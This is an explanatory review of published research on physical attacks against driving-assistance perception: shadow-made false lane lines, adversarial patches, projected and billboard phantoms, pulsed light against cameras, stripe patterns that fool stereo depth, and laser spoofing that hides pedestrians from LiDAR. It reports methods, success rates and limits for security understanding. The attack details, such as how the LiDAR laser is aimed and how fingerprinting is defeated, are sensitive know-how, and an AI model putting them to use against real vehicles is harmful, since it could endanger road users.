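*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), which the researchers expanded in a 2026 version, describes an attack that leaves the road surface untouched. A cover beside the road casts a shadow across the lane, and sunlight passing through openings in the cover forms bright strips inside the shadow. A lane detector can misidentify these strips, which the researchers call negative shadows, as painted lines.

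The researchers blame how lane software handles ordinary shadows. Because a tree's shadow can break up a lane line or make it too dark to detect, many systems first correct the brightness of shaded areas. The correction tends to treat a bright strip inside a shadow as unshaded road and leave it unchanged, so the strip keeps its contrast and line-like shape.

To test this, the researchers took simulated strips that had fooled three lane detectors and evened out the brightness inside them. The false line disappeared in 84 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the detector. The same adjustment elsewhere on the road removed it in only 2 to 18 percent. This shows that the contrast matters but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't prove that shadow correction is the cause. Real lane lines are also bright strips on a dark surface, so the detectors may be mistaking the strip for one. Of 2,000 simulated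 arrangements at the brightest setting, only 11 to 20 percent fooled a given detector.

Fooling the detector did not always steer the car off course. In a driving simulator running openpilot, a single false line never caused a dangerous maneuver. The car briefly treated the space beside the strip as part of its lane, then went back to following the real lines or the curb. The researchers had to add a second, parallel strip to form a complete false lane. The car then failed to complete a left turn, drifted into oncoming traffic or ran off the road, depending on the scene. Longer strips worked better, and at 35 meters, the longest the researchers tried, the attack succeeded in 93 percent of the combinations of scene and speed. The car ran off the road less often than it made the other two errors, mostly at 35 and 60 miles per hour.

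On a miniature road, the researchers moved an openpilot device by hand toward two strips of lamplight. The device first mistook one strip for a lane line, then the other, until its planned path lay between them. Brighter strips misled it sooner. In the brightest setting, openpilot made its first error after 10 centimeters of the 165-centimeter road, compared with 64 centimeters in the dimmest.

The full-size test used real sunlight and a 2022 Honda Civic with openpilot, in a closed area beside a building. The car made the same two errors in the same order, then steered between the strips and into cardboard barriers. Unlike the Camry test, this one covered every step from light on the ground to a collision. But the road was not very realistic, because the two real lane lines were 1.6 meters apart, which is less than half the usual width of an American lane and narrower than the car. The system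 may stop following the real lines more easily when the car can't fit between them. The paper describes one sequence of events and gives no success rate for the car.

The attack also depends on the weather and the position of the sun. The researchers used five years of sunlight records for five American cities to estimate that the sun would be strong enough and at a suitable angle for 2 to 17 percent of daylight hours, depending on the city and the height of the cover. They limited their claims to cars at Levels 1 and 2, because more automated cars often have a detailed stored map that shows where the lanes are. But some newer systems build this map from their own sensors as they drive, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents an attack on such maps using interference placed at the roadside.

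### Errors in the distance to the car ahead

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed on an open road and slows down behind other vehicles. Some systems, such as Tesla's and Subaru's, estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead with cameras alone, while others combine cameras with radar. In openpilot, the network that finds the lane lines also estimates the distance and speed of the car ahead. The planning software uses both estimates to set the car's speed.

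An attacker can therefore cause a crash without hiding the lead car from the network. If the network overestimates the distance to that car by 15 meters, the software speeds up or brakes too late. Changing only the label, so that the software classifies a car as a truck, might have no effect.

A pattern on the back of the lead vehicle can cause this kind of error. It stays in view as long as the victim follows, so the attacker doesn't have to predict where the victim will drive. Chen and colleagues describe patches that disrupt the distance estimate once the victim is within about 80 meters, but note that only some patches cause an error and lead to unsafe driving. An earlier group had shown the attack with a patch on a truck. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that the patch was large and easy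 for a driver to notice.

Zhou and colleagues made their own patch almost invisible, but they tested it through a software attack rather than a physical one. They installed malicious software on the openpilot device to alter the camera images before they reached the network. The experiments show how a car responds to a wrong distance estimate, but not that anyone could cause the same error from outside the car. The paper suggests that an attacker could display or project the patch on the lead vehicle, but the researchers didn't test this, and such faint changes in color might not work in daylight with a moving camera.

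Because the lead car grows and shifts in the image as the victim approaches, the software has to recompute the patch for every frame, within a twentieth of a second. To save time, it moves and enlarges the previous frame's patch to fit, then changes only the pixels that most affect the distance estimate. It starts the attack only when the victim is already close to the lead car and gaining on it. In simulations without a driver or emergency braking, this attack caused a collision in all 1,000 runs. When the researchers started the same attack at random moments, it succeeded in only 3.5 percent of runs.

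The researchers then installed openpilot in a 2020 Lexus. For the road test, they ran one copy of the network on the normal images and another on the altered images, and only recorded the second copy's estimates. Those estimates were an average of 15.3 meters too far for the distance to the lead car. The average error was 16.2 meters when the Lexus was parked 10 to 50 meters behind another car. In the simulations, errors of more than 10 meters had been enough to make the car suddenly accelerate.

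In a final test, the altered images did control the car. Two small robots pulled a mock car made of plastic pipe, with a photograph of a real car's rear attached, and the Lexus approached it. Without the attack, openpilot recognized the mock car and followed it at a safe distance, but with the attack, the Lexus drove into it.

When Zhou and colleagues added simulated radar to openpilot, the distance error shrank, but the car still crashed. Although a printed or digital pattern doesn't affect radar, openpilot takes a weighted average of the camera and radar measurements, so a wrong camera estimate still pulls the result away from the correct radar reading.

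### Leading a car to another destination

These attacks all end in a crash or a lane departure, which a supervising driver can at least feel beginning. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li et al., 2026) describes JackZebra, an attack designed to avoid any such sign. An attacker's vehicle drives in front of a self-driving car and shows patterns on a rear screen that lead the car to a destination the attacker has chosen.

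Before the drive, the attacker prepares a small set of patches, each of which makes the victim steer left or right by a certain amount or go straight. A camera on the attacker's vehicle tracks the victim, and software compares the victim's position and direction with the route the attacker wants it to follow. The software then displays whichever patch will correct the difference. For example, if the victim begins to turn left as its own navigation intends, the screen switches to a patch that steers it right.

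Sun and colleagues tested JackZebra in a simulator on two driving models, SimLingo and TCP, which turn camera images and navigation data directly into a planned path. With each model, the victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. For both models, the attack succeeded less often on longer routes, with 10 successes out of 13 on those with three intersections, because every intersection gives the victim another chance to return to its own route. On one route repeated in 14 combinations of weather and light, the attack failed twice because heavy rain blurred the patch and once because low sun reflected off the attacker's vehicle.

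The patches may not be the only cause of the victim's steering, because a driving model may tend to follow the vehicle in front of it anyway. The paper reports no simulated runs in which the attacker drove the same routes with a blank screen. It does report that after the patch changed, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction about three quarters of the time, which suggests the patches had some effect.

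The only physical test of JackZebra used model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen. The victim car, which had instructions to go straight, steered an average of 20 degrees left when the phone showed the left patch and 13 degrees right when it showed the right patch, compared with about 1 degree with no patch. This shows that the patches can work through a real camera, but the model car had no route to abandon and no traffic around it. No one has demonstrated the attack on a full-size car.

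To measure how normal the hijacked car looked, the researchers compared it with an unattacked car told to drive the same route. The hijacked car's path curved no more sharply, its steering changed direction about as often, and it braked hard 44 times on average, compared with 97 for the unattacked car. This comparison makes the hijacked car's driving look more normal than it would to passengers, because the unattacked car drove roughly itself and passengers would compare a hijacked taxi with the rides they are used to.

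The hijacked car also obeyed most traffic rules. At a red light, the attacker's vehicle stops and turns off its screen, and the hijacked car's own software then waits for green. The car ran none of the seven red lights in the test. It broke the rule at two of five stop signs, where it stopped behind the attacker's vehicle and then followed it across without stopping again at the line, as many human drivers do.

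Supervisors rely most on how the car moves, but a hijacked car drives as smoothly and lawfully as it would on a normal trip. The only clue is that it has taken a different road. A driver who knows the way might notice a missed turn, but could easily put it down to traffic or a road closure. Sun and colleagues consider a passenger in a driverless taxi in an unfamiliar city, who may not notice at all. Nothing would prompt the car to alert remote staff either.

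## Projected images, pulsed light and false depth

Light disappears when the attacker switches it off, whereas stickers and dirty road patches stay in place, where investigators can find them after a crash. An attacker can project an image onto the road, insert one into a billboard's video, or shine a pulsing lamp into the car's camera. Patterns that disrupt distance measurement stay in place, but they can look like ordinary stripes. Several of these attacks make the car brake for something that isn't there, and the driver may have no warning until the braking starts.

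### A projected pedestrian and a half-second stop sign

A phantom is a flat projected or displayed image that a car treats as a real object or sign. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) used a drone with a small projector to display a false traffic sign, and a Mobileye driver assistance unit in a moving car treated it as real.

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to a car that brakes and steers itself. They tested the Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware, HW 2.5 and the newer HW 3, and the Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but does not control the car.

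In the best-known test, the researchers projected a picture of a person onto a closed road and drove the HW 2.5 Tesla toward it with the cruise control set to 18 miles per hour. The car detected a pedestrian and braked. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a reprint of a *WIRED* article, reports that the researchers made a Tesla stop for a phantom pedestrian, but the researchers' own summary, published by Paganini (2020), reports that the car slowed from 18 miles per hour to 14. The same car also followed projected lane lines across a yellow line toward oncoming traffic, much as Tencent's car had followed stickers. The Mobileye unit gave the driver a wrong speed limit after the researchers projected a road sign. The projections worked at night, when the cameras could pick them up.

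An attacker who uses a digital billboard doesn't need a projector, and might be able to hack the billboard from far away. *Demo*, a short companion paper by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes inserting a stop sign into the corner of a McDonald's advertisement for half a second. The researchers played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, and the approaching HW 3 Tesla, with Autopilot on, stopped. The Mobileye unit also gave false alerts in response to altered billboard video.

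The researchers found that a false sign reliably fooled the Tesla if it stayed visible for about 0.42 seconds, and that 0.125 seconds was enough for the Mobileye. According to Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, driving systems have a time threshold so that they don't react to things like dirt on a lens. A higher threshold would block more phantoms but delay the response to real hazards. At 37 miles per hour, a car covers about 7 meters in 0.42 seconds. If it waited a full second, it would ignore a half-second phantom but travel about 10 meters farther before reacting to a real pedestrian.

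A driver could easily recognize a projected pedestrian as fake if it stayed on the road because, as Kaspersky notes, it has distorted perspective, unnatural colors and extreme contrast. If it appeared only briefly, the driver would just see a flash of light. For the billboard attack, the researchers wrote software to place the stop sign in parts of the advertisement that people were unlikely to look at. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told *WIRED* that "the driver won't even notice at all". That is a prediction, and someone looking straight at the screen could probably see a stop sign in half a second. But they would still have to connect the advertisement with their car's sudden braking.

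One limit of these demonstrations is that the television stood directly in the car's path, whereas a real billboard stands off to the side and usually farther away. Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020) reports that Tesla declined to comment on the first round of tests because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature. That objection doesn't apply to the tests with the projected pedestrian or the lane lines, which did not depend on reading signs.

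No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on later production cars, so the results describe equipment that is now at least six years old. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* includes an attack with projected lane lines, but on research platforms on a track. There is indirect evidence that newer cars might still treat a briefly shown false sign as real. Most of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a sign in memory after detecting it only briefly, and DiffSign's posters fooled two others. However, neither study used projections or half-second images.

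### Why a camera system accepts a flat image

A camera records a scene as a flat image, so a photograph of a pedestrian and a real pedestrian can produce nearly the same pixels. A detector learns from its training pictures which outlines, edges and colors go with each label. If those pictures include no projections labeled as fake, the detector isn't trained to distinguish projections from real objects.

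*PHANTOM* (2025) supports this explanation. It used anamorphic images, which are stretched drawings that look three-dimensional from one position, to fool several different detectors. It also found that the wheels and rear edges of a false car influenced one detector most. A detector that relies on such local details can report a car without checking whether the whole object makes sense on that stretch of road. This also explains why a phantom, unlike a computed patch, requires no knowledge of the network, because the attacker uses a picture of the object that the detector was built to find.

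Motion could expose a phantom, because as a car approaches, a real person's head and feet shift against the background differently from those in a flat picture on the asphalt. A system that judges each frame separately cannot use this clue, but Nassi's team built a phantom detector that does.

Other sensors could help too, but the Tesla in these tests braked for a projected person even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors can't detect one. The researchers suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car brakes even if only the camera detects an obstacle. In Ben-Gurion University's reprint, Charlie Miller, then head of vehicle security architecture at the robotaxi company Cruise, objected that LiDAR would not have been susceptible because it measures distance, and that this would protect most fully driverless cars. Ben Nassi, the lead researcher, replied that a car that ignores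 anything its other sensors don't confirm will probably have some accidents.

Miller's argument is stronger for pedestrians than for signs. LiDAR can show that the road is empty where the camera detects a person. But a billboard is a solid object, and LiDAR can't detect the image on it. To reject a stop sign shown on a billboard, the car would have to use the sign's position or the size of the panel around it.

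A false sign can also be a still, printed image. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes signs hidden in printed advertisements, which an attacker could add by breaking into a printing company's computers. In 2021 a Tesla owner, Andy Weedman, came across an accidental version. According to Futurism, his car, with Autopilot on, slowed from 35 miles per hour to a full stop because a billboard had a large stop sign printed on it. The picture was permanent and in plain view, but Weedman had to drive past several times to work out the cause. A driver who passes a hacked billboard only once has much less evidence for working out why the car stopped.

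### How pulsed light corrupts a merged picture

A phantom gives the camera a clear picture of something false. Pulsed light damages the picture before the detector receives it.

A street at night has more contrast than a camera can record in one exposure. If the exposure is long enough to show a pedestrian in dark clothes, headlights become white blobs. A shorter exposure can show the headlights but leaves the pedestrian black. Many cameras therefore use high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures of different lengths taken in quick succession.

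The merging software has to put the exposures on a common scale. Suppose light of steady brightness $L$ falls on one point of the sensor. An exposure of length $T_b$ collects an amount $L\,T_b$, so dividing by $T_b$ gives the same brightness, $L$, for every exposure. If a lamp adds an amount of light $Q_b$ during that exposure, the calculation instead gives

$$\hat{L}_b = L + \frac{Q_b}{T_b}$$

A steady lamp adds light in proportion to the length of each exposure, so the brightness estimates from all the exposures rise equally and still agree. A short pulse might fall within one exposure and miss the next, so the estimates conflict and the software merges mismatched pictures.

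Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, exploited this weakness with an attack they call FLASH. The attacker aims a pulsing lamp at the camera and doesn't need to know exactly when each exposure begins or how the software merges the exposures. The added light can make the final picture darker. Camera makers keep their merging software secret, so the researchers could not trace the darkening to a particular step. The software may reduce the brightness of the whole picture to fit a few falsely bright values, which would push everything else toward black.

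The researchers tested seven cameras indoors, with the lamp two meters away. They compared the pulsed light with a steady light of the same measured brightness and with a lamp that flashed at random intervals. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro, and about a third from a Wyze home security camera, were at least 80 percent darker under pulsed light than under steady light. Other cameras produced a brighter picture or lost contrast in only part of it.

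Pulsed light lowered the median brightness of the Wyze camera's picture from 11.2 units with no lamp to 9.0, a drop of only about a fifth. The darkening looks more dramatic in comparison with steady light, which raised the median to 68.2. Better evidence that the pulses matter is that the camera switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the 20 with steady or random light.

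HDR merging may not explain all of the effect. One of the cameras tested takes single exposures, and more than a quarter of its frames lost at least half their brightness under pulsed light. Far fewer of them lost 80 percent, which suggests that merging makes the worst failures more common.

To test driving software, the researchers put the lamp three meters in front of a parked car equipped with a comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot. Without the lamp, the screen showed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object blocked it. With the lamp pulsing, the screen showed neither path. In 23 percent of the recorded frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. In the worst frame, the cone's contrast with the background fell by 91 percent.

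The areas around a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter rather than darker, and the pedestrian stood out more from the background by the researchers' measure, although glare and a dark band covered other parts of the road. The test shows that pulsed light can degrade openpilot's camera images, but the researchers did not have access to the software's internal list of objects and the car never moved, so it is still unknown whether openpilot would miss a person or whether a moving car would hit one.

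Range also limits the attack. In simulations, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 meters, and in daylight the picture's brightness changed by less than about 8 percent even at the closest distance. On the real iPhone, the effect shrank by about four fifths between two meters and eight. A car traveling at 30 miles per hour covers 10 meters in three quarters of a second, so a roadside lamp of this strength would have very little time to affect its camera.

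A driver would see a bright lamp ahead that flickers, or seems steady if it pulses quickly enough. Neither is unusual at night, and the road looks normal apart from the glare. The missing path on openpilot's screen is a clearer clue, but the driver must look away from the road to see it. There may also be no alarm. Domeke and colleagues point out that a car may keep using a corrupted picture if the camera still delivers it in a valid format. Radar and LiDAR would still work, but they can't replace the camera for reading signs, traffic lights or lane markings.

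### How stripes change the measured distance

Some vehicles measure distance with two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. The difference, called disparity, gives the distance:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

Here $Z$ is the distance to the object, $B$ is the gap between the cameras, $d$ is the disparity, and $f$ is the focal length, with $d$ and $f$ both in pixels. To find $d$, the software takes a small area of the left image and looks for the best match along the same row of the right image. This works well for a license plate or a dent, because only one place matches.

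On a striped surface, several places match. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses the problem in terms of a matching cost $C(x,d)$, which is low when point $x$ in the left image resembles the point $d$ pixels away in the right one. If the pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\,d+ns)$$

for any whole number $n$. The software can't tell the right match from one that is a stripe or two away.

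Suppose the cameras are 30 centimeters apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the car ahead is 10 meters away. The correct disparity is 30 pixels. If stripes on the car repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 40 and 20 pixels fit equally well, and they correspond to distances of 7.5 and 15 meters. Underestimating the distance could make the following car brake unnecessarily, and overestimating it could make it brake too late.

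Researchers in Florida and Japan showed that the errors can affect a vehicle's behavior. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, and in both traditional matching software and neural networks.

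Not every striped patch works. When *DepthVanish* tested a patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7 meters, the software measured its distance as 7.1 meters. The area around a small patch probably helps the software choose the right match, so *DepthVanish* also optimizes the intervals within the pattern. The Florida researchers also found that a small pattern can be enough if the attacker places it well. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) again found repeated blocks to be among the most effective features. It also describes tests with a ground vehicle whose cameras were at the same height as an SUV's.

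A driver sees only a striped or checkered surface. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, notes that the same errors can happen without an attacker, for example near a fence with regular slats. A driver whose car brakes beside such a fence could not tell whether someone had chosen the spacing on purpose.

Attackers can use the same weakness to hide a vehicle. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) presents a camouflage texture that covers a vehicle and makes it blend into the background in the depth measurement. In tests, a full set of driving software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. The driver would still see the oddly painted vehicle ahead, but would have to notice that their own car was not slowing down.

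An attacker can also change the measured distance without leaving anything on the road. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that scratches the clear cover over a camera. In tests on a commercial stereo camera, scratches over one of the two lenses could corrupt the combined distance measurement even though the other lens's view was clear. The attacker has to touch the car beforehand, but someone in the driver's seat would see nothing unusual through the windshield.

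### When the car brakes for nothing

A driver can still brake if the car misses a stop sign, but if the car brakes for a phantom, the traffic behind is already affected by the time the driver feels it. The driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, but first has to be sure the road is clear, and a phantom that lasts half a second is gone before the driver can check. The driver behind sees brake lights on an open road and has to react with even less information.

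Tesla told the Ben-Gurion researchers that Autopilot requires a fully attentive driver ready to take over at any time. Such a driver can shorten false braking but can't prevent it.

Accidental false braking gives some idea of the danger. Drivers call it phantom braking even when no image is involved. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in February 2022 after complaints that Teslas braked unexpectedly while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. It treated this separately from automatic emergency braking, which gives audible and visible warnings when it intervenes. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports. The investigation covered nearly 695,000 cars, according to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA closed it in June 2026, after complaints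 had fallen sharply following software updates. No one had reported a crash or injury.

Honda's record was worse. Automotive Fleet reported in 2022 that NHTSA had received 278 complaints about unexpected braking in Accords and CR-Vs, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. NHTSA said such braking makes a rear-end collision more likely.

These records suggest that a single accidental false stop usually does no harm, because most of the time no one is following too closely. They are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, since someone controlling a projector or a billboard can wait until a truck is close behind.

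## Laser attacks on LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance, so a flat picture can't fool it, as Charlie Miller pointed out in his objection to the phantom tests. But LiDAR works by collecting reflected laser light, and an attacker can send it laser light of their own. The errors then appear in the 3D points themselves, before any software has tried to recognize an object.

Laser attacks on LiDAR affect only cars that have the sensor. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026) contrasts Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, with Waymo and most other manufacturers, which combine several types of sensor. In China, LiDAR has become such a mark of advanced driver assistance that dealers attach plastic imitations to cars that lack it, according to *Fake Lidars On Cars Are Becoming A Status Symbol in China* (Herger, 2026). The exposed cars therefore include both driverless cars and cars with a supervising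 driver.

### How outside light becomes a false point

A LiDAR fires a short pulse of infrared light in a known direction and times the reflection. The light covers the distance $d$ twice, out and back, so

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 million meters per second, and $t$ is the time between firing and return. If the reflection arrives after 200 billionths of a second, the light has traveled 60 meters and the object is 30 meters away. The LiDAR repeats this in thousands of directions to build up its cloud of points.

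A basic LiDAR cannot tell its own light from another laser's. If an attacker's pulse reaches the sensor 100 billionths of a second after the LiDAR fires, the formula gives a distance of 15 meters. The LiDAR then records a point at that distance in the direction it was measuring, even if the road there is empty. The attacker can choose the false point's distance but not its direction, which depends on where the LiDAR is aimed.

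The same pulse can also displace a true point, because LiDARs by default record only one return per direction and a false return can take the place of the real one. Hau, Co and colleagues used this to put false points behind an object, which in effect moved the object's own points away from it. Another method moves the points so close to the sensor that the LiDAR discards them as unreliable. Both methods remove the object's shape from the point cloud.

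### From ten false points to a whole car

The first published attack, by Petit and colleagues in 2015, sent the LiDAR's own pulses back to it. Light needs time to reach the attacker's device and return, so the false points could never appear nearer than the device. The attack was therefore of little use for making a car brake, since the attacker would be closer to the car than the false object.

Shin, Kim and colleagues removed this limit in 2017. Early LiDARs fire in a fixed sequence, so a device that senses one pulse can predict the next and time a false return to arrive early. The group could place about ten points, in a single horizontal line, between the LiDAR and their own equipment. They also tried saturation, shining a strong, steady laser into the receiver to drown out real reflections. This made a metal plate about 40 centimeters across disappear for less than four seconds. Hiding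 a larger object, or hiding one for longer, would have taken a far more powerful laser.

Ten false points are too few to resemble a car. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) improved the equipment until it produced about 100 points, about 60 of them stable. To test whether these could fool Apollo, they tried a false wall and various other shapes and angles, but Apollo did not report an obstacle for any of them.

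The reason is that Apollo's processing usually filters out a handful of stray points. The software first discards points that a stored map places outside the road. It then divides the rest into a grid and calculates quantities such as the number of points and the height of the highest one for each cell. A neural network uses these to estimate how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle. The software joins the likely cells into clusters, drops the weak clusters and draws a box around each of the others. The researchers suspected that their pattern was too narrow, because the laser could affect only 8 degrees of the LiDAR's view. At 5 meters, where they wanted the obstacle to appear, that is about 70 centimeters, less than half the width of a car.

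The researchers therefore looked for weaknesses in the network, as designers of sticker attacks do. Their software searched for arrangements of points that the laser could produce and the network would mistake for an obstacle. An ordinary step-by-step search succeeded only 30 percent of the time, because it tended to get stuck on a mediocre pattern that no small change could improve. Starting the search from many positions raised the rate to about 75 percent.

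Cao and colleagues measured the laser's effect indoors, then used software to add the false points to recordings of real roads. In Apollo's simulator, one attack made a moving car brake hard, and another kept a car that was waiting at a red light from moving off. The researchers never aimed a laser at a car in traffic, and they assumed that the attacker knew exactly how the network worked.

### What newer LiDARs block

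Nearly all of this early work used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine LiDARs, six of them newer designs, and found that the VLP-16 was even more vulnerable than earlier papers had reported. With better optics, their laser injected over 6,000 false points across more than 80 degrees. A nearby car takes up about 2,000 points and 15 degrees, so an attacker could inject the full shape of a car without searching for weaknesses in the detection network.

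The group reported injection results for seven LiDARs and could make false points form a chosen shape on only one, the VLP-16. A related Velodyne model fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. The newer models have features that disrupt the attacker's timing or filter out foreign pulses. Manufacturers added these features to keep LiDARs on nearby cars from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

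One such feature is randomized timing. The LiDAR varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can no longer predict when the next one will fire. If the prediction is wrong by $\Delta t$, the false point lands in the wrong place by

$$e = \frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

A timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a LiDAR point by 1.5 meters. Typical displacement ranged from 1.5 meters on one LiDAR model to 110 meters on another, enough to smear a car-shaped pattern along the line of sight.

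The researchers fed these measured errors into object detectors to calculate how often the detectors would still report a false car. With a predictable LiDAR, five types of detector reported the false car in 80 to 100 percent of cases. With randomized timing, the averages fell to between 16 and 34 percent. But the protection depended heavily on the detector's training data. One detector trained on the public nuScenes dataset reported the false car every time, with or without randomization, and needed as few as ten points.

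The other feature is pulse fingerprinting, which only one of the models the group tested has. That LiDAR sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap and appears to accept a return only if the gap matches. The researchers could still get 113 false points past this check because some of their pulses matched the gap by chance. Longer codes would be harder to match but would require more laser light, which could exceed eye-safety limits.

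Those 113 points are enough to fake a car but not to hide a real one. When the researchers thinned a false car to 100 points, the attack's success fell by only 3 percent on average, assuming the attacker can get the surviving points into roughly the right places. Hiding a real car requires removing nearly all of its points, and fingerprinting cut the success of hiding attacks by 63 percent on average compared with the VLP-16. Cars that remember traffic signs show a similar imbalance between faking and hiding attacks.

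Randomized timing gives much less protection against hiding, because the attacker doesn't need to control where the points end up. The group's new attack, high-frequency removal, sends pulses more often than the LiDAR fires, so an attack pulse is likely to arrive whenever the LiDAR is waiting for a reflection, and the recorded distance is random. The points that made up a pedestrian or a car scatter into noise. Outdoors, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for over ten seconds. It worked against most of the LiDARs with randomized timing, but had little effect on the one with fingerprinting.

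*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that jamming is usually detectable because the point density changes abruptly. Recovering the lost scene is harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the points become almost random noise, with no structure left for software to work out what was there. A car might therefore detect that its LiDAR had failed without detecting a pedestrian in front of it.

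### Hitting a car at 60 kilometers per hour

All these tests used a stationary LiDAR. Before 2025, the fastest target in a published test moved at about 5 kilometers per hour and was no more than 10 meters from the laser. A roadside attacker has to keep the beam on a sensor the size of a coffee can as it approaches, and at 100 meters, a beam aimed one degree off misses by 1.7 meters. Earlier groups aimed by hand or used an ordinary camera to find the LiDAR. In a later comparison, the camera method failed at 10 meters because the sensor looked too small.

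Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, aimed a laser at a distant LiDAR by tracking the light it emits. A working LiDAR constantly sends out infrared pulses, so an infrared camera shows it as a bright spot even when the sensor is too far away to make out. Software follows the spot from frame to frame, predicts its position when the camera misses it, and turns the laser toward it. The beam is wide enough to tolerate small aiming errors, and the system could aim at a car 110 meters away. Its parts cost about $2,300, though the group also used more than $11,000 worth of laboratory equipment.

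The group also found a way around fingerprinting. More frequent pulses are more likely to match the gap that the LiDAR checks for, but they overheat the laser and weaken its light. The new version of the attack fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the object to be hidden, so the laser can cool between scans. The attacker needs to know roughly where the LiDAR is pointing, but not exactly when it fires. In a stationary test on two LiDARs with fingerprinting, the older version removed at most 20 percent of the points, while the new one removed 96 to 100 percent. In a 15-second outdoor test, the new version kept Apollo's detector from detecting a car 12 meters away 98 percent of the time.

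For the road test, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a straight, flat private road at 10 to 60 kilometers per hour, four times at each speed. The laser stood at the roadside, and a pedestrian stood 10 meters from it, just outside the lane. The researchers tested the older attack on a LiDAR with randomized timing and the new one on a LiDAR with fingerprinting. The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack results are from the runs at 60 kilometers per hour.

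| Distance to pedestrian | Randomized timing, under attack | Randomized timing, no attack | Fingerprinting, under attack | Fingerprinting, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

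On the LiDAR without fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 meters away. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 meters. A car at 60 kilometers per hour needs about 20 meters to brake, so software that first detected the pedestrian at that distance would have no time to spare. The attack was no less effective at 60 kilometers per hour than at 10, which suggests that the aiming system could keep up with the car.

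The attack on the LiDAR with fingerprinting clearly worked beyond 50 meters, where the detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack and never with it. Between 20 and 30 meters, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the test can't show whether the attack had any effect at the distance where a car would have to brake. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success at short range to moments when their equipment failed to sense the LiDAR's scan. Their headline success rate of at least 96 percent applies only to the LiDAR without fingerprinting.

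They also used a laser to place a false wall in front of a car traveling at 60 kilometers per hour, with an older Velodyne LiDAR that had predictable timing. The wall had about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 meters away, and about 250 at 50 to 60 meters. A few frames might be enough to make an automated car brake, but randomized timing would prevent an attacker from building such a wall.

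### What happened to an automated vehicle

A person was driving in these high-speed runs, so the tests show what the LiDAR recorded but not how an automated car would have reacted. To test the reaction, the researchers used PIXKIT, a vehicle sold for developing automated driving, and controlled it with the open-source software Autoware.ai. This was the first published test of laser attacks on a vehicle that was driving itself.

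Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 meters short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. When the researchers used the laser to hide the mock car, the vehicle drove into it. In a second test, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The vehicle traveled at only 5 kilometers per hour in the collision test and 15 in the false wall test, because the researchers wanted to avoid damage and had limited space.

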